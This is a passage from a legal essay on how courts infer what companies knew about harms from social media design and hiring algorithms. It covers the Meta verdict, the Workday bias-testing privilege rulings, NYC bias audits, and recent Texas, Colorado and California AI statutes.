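The verdict established a lower level of culpability than many headlines suggested. Jurors found both Meta and Google negligent. They also answered yes to a question on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) about whether Meta knew "or should it reasonably have known" that Instagram was dangerous to minors. A juror who thought Meta was merely careless could have given that answer. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta,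 and $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from Google.

Punitive damages required a stronger finding. On a second Los Angeles Superior Court *Verdict Form*, the jury found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The finding does not specify which of the three the jurors had in mind. California's definition of malice covers an intention to injure, but also despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. So the finding does not establish that either company meant to hurt children, but it does mean the jury thought each had done something worse than overlook a risk.

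YouTube's lawyers argued that no evidence showed the company "actually believed its service was harming youth", according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' motions on June 9. The plaintiff's lawyers quote her ruling in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). She found substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety. In the milder passage they quote on Google, she wrote that YouTube had put its profits ahead of safety concerns. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The punitive award against Google looks more vulnerable than the one against Meta.

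### When a warning counts as the organization's knowledge

For ordinary liability, an organization generally knows what an employee knows if the fact matters to her duties, whether or not she tells anybody. The vendor's data scientist works on the screener's features, so the vendor has known about the gap penalty for as long as she has. If an accountant at the vendor heard about the penalty over lunch, his knowledge would not count as the vendor's in the same way.

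To win punitive damages, a plaintiff usually has to show that someone senior was involved. Under California's punitive damages statute, an officer, director or managing agent of a corporation must have committed the malicious act, authorized or ratified it, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for Title VII. It tied punitive damages to the conduct of managers, but excused an employer whose managers had acted against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law. An alarmed chat between two researchers can therefore help prove negligence without supporting punitive damages, unless it reached someone with authority.

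The content of the warning matters as much as its route. If the data scientist emails the product manager that she is "a bit worried" about the gap feature, the manager has learned of a risk, and releasing the model without checking may be reckless. If she attaches the pass rates, the manager knows the feature's effect. Proof of purpose would have to come from the manager's reply or later actions. Neither email shows that the employer knew anything, unless a court treats the vendor as the employer's agent.

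An executive can also receive a warning and not be persuaded by it. Zuckerberg acknowledged that staff who worked on well-being had concerns about the filters, so he knew of the claim. Whether he consciously disregarded a danger depends on whether he believed there was one. The dissenting executive's email is damaging on that point because she predicted that the proof he wanted would not exist for many years. A jury may reasonably doubt someone who demands evidence he has reason to think won't exist for years, but it may also believe him.

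### Hindsight and selective quotation

People judge warnings differently once they know how things turned out. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Most of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not paying. Jurors in a case about a harmful model always know that harm occurred. One partial remedy is to show them the other warnings that the manager who received the warning got that month, most of which probably weren't followed by harm.

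Lawyers also choose what to quote. Suppose a company's staff write two million messages about a product, and one in 100,000 is a joke or an exaggeration that would sound terrible in court. The company will have about twenty such messages, however careful it is. Finding one proves very little until someone establishes who wrote it, who read it and what they did.

The best-known message in the Meta litigation reads differently depending on how much of the exchange is quoted. Lanier told jurors that an employee had called Instagram "like a drug" and the staff "basically pushers". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, published a longer extract from exhibits in a parallel federal case, in which "Lol, I mean, all social media" comes just before the line about pushers. That sounds like banter about a whole industry. The Markup (2026) quotes more of the exchange, including the researcher's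 comment that people were "binging on IG so much they can't feel reward anymore", which is harder to dismiss as a joke.

Sometimes context makes a quotation much less damaging. In the federal case, lawyers confronted a YouTube executive with a 2012 email containing the words "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". He testified, according to Newswav, that the document was about an app for video creators, so the sentence "doesn't even make sense". American courts generally let a party insist that jurors see the rest of a document that the other side has quoted in part, but this doesn't help with the choice of which documents to show.

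Google replied to the email that such excerpts show its teams looking for problems, which is true of some of them. In a 2018 slide deck that the Tech Oversight Project lists, YouTube staff concluded that autoplay might be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night could help. The deck could be evidence of care or of conscious disregard, depending on what YouTube did about autoplay after 2018.

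## How record-keeping can hide what an organization knew

The jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* saw Meta's research because staff had put it in ordinary presentations and emails, which companies usually have to hand over when sued. This gave companies that followed the trial a reason to keep their records differently. Many ways of doing so are lawful, and most also have honest uses, so a missing record is harder to interpret than an embarrassing one.

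### Testing run through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, but not the facts they discussed. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company had learned that a foreign subsidiary was paying government officials to win business. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about such payments, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, but that the agency could still question the managers, who could not use the privilege to avoid saying whether they had paid an official.

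Suppose the HR analyst in the résumé screener case emails the employer's lawyer that women pass at 0.67 times the men's rate and asks whether that is legal. Privilege covers the email but not the fact that 300 men and 200 women passed, and a plaintiff who gets the hiring records can calculate the ratio herself. A bias test is harder to classify, because someone has to choose which applicants to include and which groups to compare before there is a ratio to disclose.

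On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler had to classify bias tests that the vendor Workday had run on its Candidate Skills Match feature. The plaintiffs in Derek Mobley's suit against Workday wanted the tests' data, code and results. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the feature compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. In response to the plaintiffs' request, one of Workday's own lawyers declared that lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice, and that only people who needed them for that purpose could see them. Workday had not sent the results to any regulator.

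Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, sets out the plaintiffs' reply in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. They argued that data scientists had written the code and regulations had dictated the testing method, so these were facts that a lawyer's presence could not make secret. Beeler accepted the rule in *Upjohn* but thought it did not settle the matter, because *Upjohn* concerned what employees had told a lawyer. She relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia, under which the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it are protected because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls it "a striking development" that she did not treat the test data as underlying facts. He contrasts the order with one in a copyright suit against OpenAI, where a court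 treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as a business document although lawyers had apparently helped make it.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that Workday had not given it up by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed. Workday would put the privilege at risk if it argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be fair. For now, it can tell customers that it tests for bias and withhold the results from applicants.

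Workday had to hand over its EEO-1 reports and its documents for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which monitors hiring by federal contractors. Beeler found these records relevant to Workday's "knowledge of potential demographic disparities" because the company hires with the same tools it sells, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. An EEO-1 report covers a company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected. Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. She dismissed a request for applicants' names as moot because the plaintiffs had said in other papers that they did not need them.

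The plaintiffs asked Judge Rita Lin to overturn the order. On June 24 she left it in place, calling the privilege ruling "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law." The ruling does not bind other courts, and Lin may have thought only that it was reasonable, since district judges review such orders deferentially.

The ruling on privilege is defensible, but the ruling on customer data makes its effect larger, because *Upjohn* rests on the assumption that the other side can get the facts some other way. An expert with the applicants' records and scores could run a new test without seeing the lawyers' version. The plaintiffs could still seek those records from the employers. But in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), issued in January, Judge Lin noted that their lawyers had received Workday's customer list on October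 7, 2025 and had not sent a single subpoena. Gafni's *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick* (2026) reports that Workday did not claim privilege over a 2023 audit of another feature, Spotlight, which an outside consultant had done to satisfy a New York City law.

### Not testing, or not collecting the data

An employer that never tested for bias has no results to withhold. If it never thought about bias, it also wasn't willfully blind, because it neither suspected a gap nor deliberately avoided finding one. To show willful blindness, a plaintiff needs a record of the decision not to test, such as an email turning down a test because of what it might show. People who avoid a test for that reason will probably also avoid putting the reason in writing.

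Employers may also lack the data that a test requires. In court filings of November 10, 2026, Workday criticized the plaintiffs' expert for not analyzing age. The expert could not, because the data from discovery contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The missing ages make the alleged discrimination harder to measure, but they are not evidence of concealment, since American employers commonly avoid asking applicants their age for fear that the question will look discriminatory.

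Experts can estimate a missing trait, for instance by inferring age from graduation dates or sex from first names. Mistakes make a real gap look smaller. If an expert guesses the sex of 10% of the men and 10% of the women wrongly, the résumé screener's 30% and 20% pass rates become

apparent men: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%

apparent women: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.72.

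Federal rules generally forbid American lenders to ask a borrower's race or sex, but require mortgage lenders to record both. *Awareness in Practice* (2020), by Miranda Bogen, Aaron Rieke and Shazeda Ahmed, found that companies' access to such data varies widely between credit, employment and health care. A lender with no record of its car-loan customers' race may have been obeying the rules. An employer that collects applicants' sex on a voluntary form and then removes it from the file before anyone can compare pass rates by sex has less of an excuse, though it may say it was protecting recruiters from bias. A court could ask whether it kept a separate copy for testing.

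### Warnings that leave out the finding

Suppose a vendor has a test result on file showing that women pass at 0.67 times the rate of men, but its model card warns only that "performance may vary across demographic groups". That warning is true of almost every model, so the employer learns nothing about this model from it, yet the vendor can later cite it as proof that it disclosed the problem.

Securities law has the clearest precedents on general warnings that conceal a known problem. In 2018, Google staff discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would probably bring immediate attention from regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described privacy failures as possibilities, had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit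 let the investors' suit go ahead, because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead people when it has already happened. In 2023 it applied similar reasoning to Facebook over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of users' data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the case.

The memo was important because it suggested that senior people knew of the bug when the company issued the vague warning. The vendor's dated bias test could be similar evidence of what the vendor knew, but it is hard to find someone with a claim to bring. Investors rely on what a company tells them when they buy shares, whereas the women the screener rejected never saw the model card. The employer did see it and might sue the vendor for misrepresentation, but only after learning of the test.

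### Knowledge divided by contract

Under Workday's standard contract, each customer owns its applicants' data. Workday may disclose the data when the law requires, but the customer may go to court to stop it. Beeler therefore held that Workday did not control the data, because it had no right to obtain them on demand. Judge Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday still possessed the data, since they were on its servers. In July the court found that it did not, because the data are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely entering, as Strydom reports. Some of the employers the plaintiffs eventually subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday instead.

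The contract is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide anything. Job applications contain a lot of personal information, so an employer has good reason to stop its software vendor from browsing through them. But the contract also makes a claim against the vendor take much more work to prove, because the proposed classes cover applicants to hundreds of employers and plaintiffs would have to collect the records one employer at a time. And a vendor that cannot see its customers' pass rates can truthfully say that it did not know them, even if its own tests gave it a fair idea of what they were.

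Strydom advises employers that use a vendor's system not to assume that the vendor's tests will be available to defend their own decisions. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) suggests negotiating, before signing, for access to scoring data and the results of any bias tests. An employer that asked for the results and was refused could then show that it had tried to get them. If the employer's own lawyers had instead added a clause forbidding the vendor to send the employer any bias results, a court might well see that as a deliberate step to avoid knowledge.

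### Audits that pass

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that poorly defined audits can give false assurance about a system, which they call audit-washing. A company can do this without falsifying any figures, by choosing what the auditor examines. In 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and hiring tests, publicized an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the auditors had looked only at a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates.

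New York City tried to standardize such audits. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to hire or promote people to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, including selection ratios by sex and race. They must also tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law sets no failing ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 and keeps using the tool still complies, though plaintiffs can use that figure under other laws.

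The city's rules leave an employer several ways to obtain a better figure:

- A tool counts only if its score outweighs every other criterion, is the sole basis for a decision, or can overrule a human conclusion. The employer judges for itself whether that describes its practice.
- Age and disability are outside the audit. An audit of Workday's tools under this law would reveal nothing about the age claim that 15,000 people have joined.
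- Employers may use pooled data from several users of the same tool. Suppose the résumé screener's vendor adds other clients' records, in which 2,700 of 9,000 men and 2,700 of 9,000 women passed. The pooled rates are 3,000 ÷ 10,000 for men and 2,900 ÷ 10,000 for women, so the ratio is 0.97. The employer's own 0.67 has disappeared.
- For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, although an employer may advance only the top quarter. If the screener's scores follow bell curves of equal width, 56.3% of men and 43.7% of women would score above the median. The ratio would be 0.78 for the same model.

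*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules for auditing hiring algorithms let an employer leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if it publicly discloses the choice. Auditors also decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino review audits done under the law and list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems. They work for a company that sells audit software, so they gain from stricter rules, but a plain reading of the rules supports their objections.

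Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures. The title refers to the fact that nobody outside the company can tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is breaking the law.

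The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, after his staff examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had received two complaints in those two years, but few applicants will complain about software they have not been told about. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports, and made 13 recommendations.

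The city promised improvements, and the department has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department in all areas. Better inspection could catch employers that publish nothing, but it could do little about a ratio of 0.97 that an employer reached by following the rules.

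### How paperwork becomes proof of fairness

A flattering audit matters more if judges take it at face value. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, spent decades studying how judges came to accept earlier kinds of paperwork that way. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination without defining compliance. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and their lawyers came to regard these as what the law required, and judges gradually adopted that view. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity" because the organizations the law was supposed to regulate had supplied its meaning.

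In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and her colleagues coded more than a thousand federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges more often mentioned structures such as antidiscrimination policies and grievance procedures, and more often treated them as a sign that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether they worked. Judges deferred most when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory depended on something nobody could observe directly.

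Intent can't be observed directly, and an opaque model makes it even harder to infer. Bias audits could therefore well be the next structure that judges accept without scrutiny. Judges have relied on similar structures before. Justice Scalia, for example, gave weight to Wal-Mart's written policy against discrimination, although the plaintiffs were complaining about what managers did in practice.

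Edelman's evidence stops in 1999 and concerns human decision-makers, and formal structures sometimes work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 workplaces over three decades. Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity ended up with more women and Black people in management, while diversity training did little. Courts should therefore find out what a structure does before counting it in the employer's favor. That should be easier for an audit than for a grievance procedure, because an expert can recalculate the ratio if the applicants' records are available and not only the summary.

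### Whether firms test less when tests can hurt them

Companies can reasonably object that if plaintiffs can demand every bias test, careful lawyers will advise against running any, and the bias will remain. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that forcing firms to disclose what they know can reduce how much they try to find out.

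Courts have mostly rejected the argument that companies will stop reviewing their own conduct if those reviews can be used against them. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety meetings, and the company claimed a privilege for "self-critical analysis". The Ninth Circuit refused, reasoning that companies review safety to avoid accidents and lawsuits and would continue to do so without the privilege. That reasoning is weaker for hiring software, because a shipping company sees its accidents, while an employer may never see a disparity unless it looks for one.

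Much depends on how likely the employer thinks a lawsuit is. Suppose it believes there is a 30% chance that its screener has a serious gap. A test costs $20,000 and replacing a faulty model costs $100,000. If the gap exists and the employer leaves it alone, there is a chance *s* that applicants will sue and win $2 million. If it replaces the model but applicants obtain the old test, the same chance of a suit costs it $1.5 million for past rejections. Its expected costs are

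no test: 0.3 × *s* × 2,000,000 = 600,000 *s*

test that stays secret: 20,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 = 50,000

test that applicants can obtain: 50,000 + 0.3 × *s* × 1,500,000 = 50,000 + 450,000 *s*.

A secret test is worth running once *s* is above about 8%, and a test that applicants can obtain is worth running only above 33%. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The companies' reply is right about employers between those thresholds, who would test only if applicants couldn't obtain the results. Employers below 8% wouldn't test even in secret, and those above 33% would test anyway. With two complaints in two years, most New York employers probably thought their risk was close to zero, and a privilege would not have led them to test.

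### Protecting, requiring and rewarding tests

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results confidential if it takes appropriate corrective action on any likely violation it finds. It loses this protection if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and not reviews of existing loan files. If employment law had the same rule, an employer could protect an experiment that ran identical résumés under different names, but plaintiffs could still obtain the pass rates of its real applicants. This rule is better than the attorney-client privilege Workday obtained, because that privilege protects the test whether or not anyone fixes the model.

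Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, require employers to keep an automated decision system's input and output data for at least four years, along with any data used to customize the system for a particular employer. The employer in the résumé screener case would therefore have to keep its applicants' scores. The rules may not cover the vendor's results for the shelved variant, because the vendor built that variant for its clients generally.

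The same rules make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. A court may consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it covered, what it showed and how the employer responded. Testing therefore does little to help an employer that found a gap and did nothing, and a narrow audit helps less than a broad one. This is a sensible answer to audit-washing if judges examine scope and response, but Edelman's findings suggest that some will only check that a certificate exists.

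An employer that claims credit for a test has to reveal it, and so give up any privilege over it. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to separate tests meant for legal advice from tests meant for regulators, and notes that laws requiring routine audits make it harder to claim that an audit was legal work. The separation is legitimate, but a company could use it to run a confidential test, learn which groups and time periods look bad, and then commission a public audit that avoids them. Plaintiffs would see only the public audit. California's evidence code also forbids drawing any inference from a party's use of a privilege, so in the state's own courts nobody could argue that the company withheld the first test because it was damaging.

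The strongest remedy, and the narrowest, is the adverse inference, which lets a court assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have had it. Under the federal rules of procedure, a court may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party meant to keep them from the other side. This covers a vendor that wipes its bias tests after being sued, but not one that never ran the tests.

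Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, enforcement agencies may infer that an employer's selection process has an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the required data on adverse impact and employs fewer people from a group than the labor market would suggest. The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines, but even if they survive, this inference covers only the disparity, not whether anyone knew of it. Inferring knowledge would require more evidence, such as an inexpensive test that other employers routinely run and a colleague's written suggestion that this employer run it too.

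## Whether liability for learned models should depend on intent

Courts struggle to infer what an organization knew about a model's harm when nobody tested for it. A legislature could avoid the problem by making employers and vendors liable for the harm regardless of what they knew. Disparate impact law does roughly that for employers. Several legislatures have recently written rules specifically for AI, and they disagree about whether intent should matter.

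### The case for requiring intent

Intent affects how much blame someone deserves. If the EEOC's allegations were true, somebody at iTutorGroup decided that older tutors should not get interviews. The employer in the résumé screener case licensed a tool and never thought about women's career breaks. These are different wrongs, and the difference is a good reason to punish the first more heavily. Title VII already does this by reserving compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. But the difference is a much weaker reason to let the second employer keep using its screener.

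A company should also be able to tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. That is hard if the law forbids unequal results in general, because results can be unequal in several ways. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on proposed AI laws, lists selection rates, false positive rates and accuracy among the measures on which groups may differ, and no model can equalize them all. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and that 300 of the men and 200 of the women would do it well. A screener that passes exactly those people makes no mistakes, but its selection rate for women is 0.67 times its rate for men. To pass 250 of each, it would have to pass 50 unsuitable women and reject 50 of the 300 suitable men, while rejecting no suitable women.

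This is a fair complaint about a statute that simply bans disparities. Title VII gives employers more notice, since courts usually look at selection rates, and an employer with a perfect screener would win on a business necessity defense.

Fear of liability may also keep useful products off the market. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue against intent requirements for AI but accept that they protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let a state punish someone for online threats without proof that he had some awareness of how threatening they were. Without that requirement, speakers may censor themselves for fear that a court will misjudge them. Similarly, an employer that fears lawsuits may keep biased managers even when a less biased model is available.

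Liability for unequal results need not discourage employers from adopting less biased models. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, imagines two employers whose managers underrate women. One switches to a model that still gives women lower scores, but by a smaller margin. The other hears about biased algorithms and leaves its managers in charge. Under the European law she describes, the employer that switched can probably justify its model as the least biased method available, while the one that kept its managers may lose its case, because the law would compare each method with its realistic alternatives.

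The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion also argues that employers who fear liability for disparities will balance groups by race or sex. A narrower definition of disparity would reduce that pressure. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) counts only "unjustified" disparities, where a decision favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. The measured disparity depends on which traits the comparison holds equal. Comparing men and women with identical employment gaps might make the screener's disparity vanish, because the gap penalty produces it. Comparing people with the same estimated ability to do the job avoids that mistake, but an estimate built on biased managers' ratings will repeat their bias.

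### What ignorance is worth

An intent requirement is hard to apply to a learned model, because the model has no mind for a court to examine and the defendant holds most of the evidence about what the people who built and deployed it intended. The requirement can also reward a company for staying ignorant, and the reward can be large.

Suppose a bias test costs $50,000 and has a 0.4 probability of finding a disparity. Fixing the model costs $200,000 and ends the employer's risk of liability. If the disparity remains, the employer faces a 0.3 chance of a $2 million judgment, an expected cost of $600,000. An employer that is liable for a known disparity will therefore fix it.

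If only known disparities create liability, the expected costs are

no test: 0

test: 50,000 + 0.4 × 200,000 = 130,000.

If impact alone creates liability, they are

no test: 0.4 × 0.3 × 2,000,000 = 240,000

test: 50,000 + 0.4 × 200,000 = 130,000.

An employer that cares only about money will avoid testing its model for bias if it is liable only for bias it knows about, and will run the test if it is liable for the model's impact regardless of what it knows. The model is just as likely to be biased under either rule.

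A rule that requires purpose doesn't penalize an employer for finding a disparity. Under *Feeney*, an employer that tests its model, finds a disparity and keeps the model to save $200,000 has acted "in spite of" the effect on women, so it has not discriminated intentionally. But the employer also has no legal reason to spend $50,000 on the test or to pay for the fix.

Courts could reduce the reward for ignorance by treating willful blindness as knowledge. Let *q* be the chance that a court would treat this employer's failure to test as willful blindness. Not testing then costs 240,000 × *q* on average, and testing becomes cheaper once *q* exceeds

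130,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.54.

An employer that thinks a disparity is less likely than not would probably not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, which requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. The doctrine would mostly apply to employers that had already received a complaint or seen worrying figures.

Impact liability has its own weak point, which is the 0.3 chance of a judgment. Testing pays only if that chance is above

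130,000 ÷ (0.4 × 2,000,000) ≈ 0.16.

Few rejected applicants learn enough to sue and win, so the real chance may well be lower than 16%. If it is, an impact rule would produce no more testing than a knowledge rule.

### Texas requires intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, makes liability for discrimination depend on intent. The discrimination section of the Act, *H.B. No. 149*, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class" and adds that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. A 2024 draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had included unlawful "impact" in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, so the legislature moved from effects to intent. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points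 out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the section adds little for employers.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and must give a company written notice and 60 days to correct the violation before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured.

The woman with the employment gap could not sue under the act and might not even be able to complain under it. The attorney general's power to demand information starts with a complaint through his website. The act provides that website for a "consumer", a term it defines to exclude people acting in an employment context. Most of the information the act lists for him to request describes the system, such as its purpose, inputs, performance measures and known limitations. That information could reveal a disparity, but to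 prove intent he would need the developers' messages, which he could seek only under a final clause covering other documents he reasonably needs.

The act also protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing or feedback from others. This protection would be valuable under an impact rule, because the employer in the calculation could test without fear of liability. It is an odd fit for an intent rule and would have suited the 2024 draft better. A company can hardly learn from a test that it meant to discriminate, although its head office might discover that a recruitment team had.

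### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. That law would have required organizations that deployed certain high-risk systems to run risk-management programs (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Its replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

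The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires deployers to tell people that they use automated technology in important decisions such as hiring. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, as far as is commercially reasonable, let that person ask for a human to reconsider. Vendors and deployers must keep records for at least three years. The vendor's records must include version identifiers and change logs, which could show when someone added the employment-gap feature.

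The new law leaves the standard for discrimination to Colorado's existing statutes. It makes clear that developers and deployers can both be liable under them, that using automated technology doesn't excuse discrimination, and that a contract can't shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their "relative fault", so the two companies will probably argue about what each knew, even if the claimant doesn't have to prove it. In the screener case, the employer would point to the variant the vendor shelved, and the vendor would point to the pass rates the employer ignored.

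State of mind also affects enforcement. The attorney general normally has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation of the notice and record-keeping rules, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. His office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the phrase is undefined and doesn't bind the office later. The fair notice argument is reasonable here, because a company can't plan around an official's unexplained sense of what is egregious.

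A smaller problem comes from the requirement that a vendor tell its customers about a tool's "known limitations" and "known risks". A vendor that has never compared pass rates by sex knows of no limitation to report, so the requirement gives vendors some reason to avoid testing, as the knowledge rule did in the calculation.

California's AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46* and in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm or suicide among the reasons for the law.

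AB 316 does not create liability or supply a missing state of mind. An employer accused of disparate treatment could no longer blame its screening software, but it could still deny that anyone meant to exclude women, because that denial challenges the plaintiff's proof and is not the forbidden defence. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did, which comes close to saying that the system acted on its own. The law will matter most in negligence cases, where it stops defendants from blaming the machine and leaves the jury to decide whether people were careful.

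### Mr. James's swim

A country can drop the intent requirement even for disparate treatment, as Britain has for its equivalent, direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a husband and wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mrs. James got in free and Mr. James had to pay. The Court of Appeal ruled for the council because it looked for the council's own reason for the charge, and nobody at the council had anything against men. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision and treated the council's motive as irrelevant. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* summarizes the Lords' test as whether Mr. James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

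This goes further than *Manhart*, the American pension case, in which the plan itself sorted people by sex. The council's rule mentioned only pension age, but pension age separated men and women aged 60 to 64 perfectly. The employment gap doesn't separate the sexes nearly as well, because men take career breaks too. European courts treat a criterion as inherently discriminatory when it is inextricably linked to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. Kelly-Lyth notes that the courts have not settled whether an overlap of 90% or 80% would be enough. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose that a claimant show both that an input has this link and that the model used that input to treat her worse. A screener that lowered scores for maternity leave would probably meet both conditions, but one that lowered them for any employment gap probably would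 not.

Direct discrimination can also arise through a decision-maker's bias, which can be unconscious. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some common forms of algorithmic bias may count as direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth explains that this includes a model that has learned from earlier biased decisions to prefer one group's traits. On this view, if the retraining experiment described earlier showed that the model in the screener case was using gaps as a stand-in for sex, that might establish liability in Britain without any evidence about the vendor or the employer.

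Kelly-Lyth compares such a model to a paper form that deducts five points from anyone who went to a girls' school. The employer is liable regardless of what the person adding up the points was thinking, and she sees no reason to treat software differently. She contrasts this with Australian law, which requires a "person" to have discriminated and so may not cover a decision that no human made.

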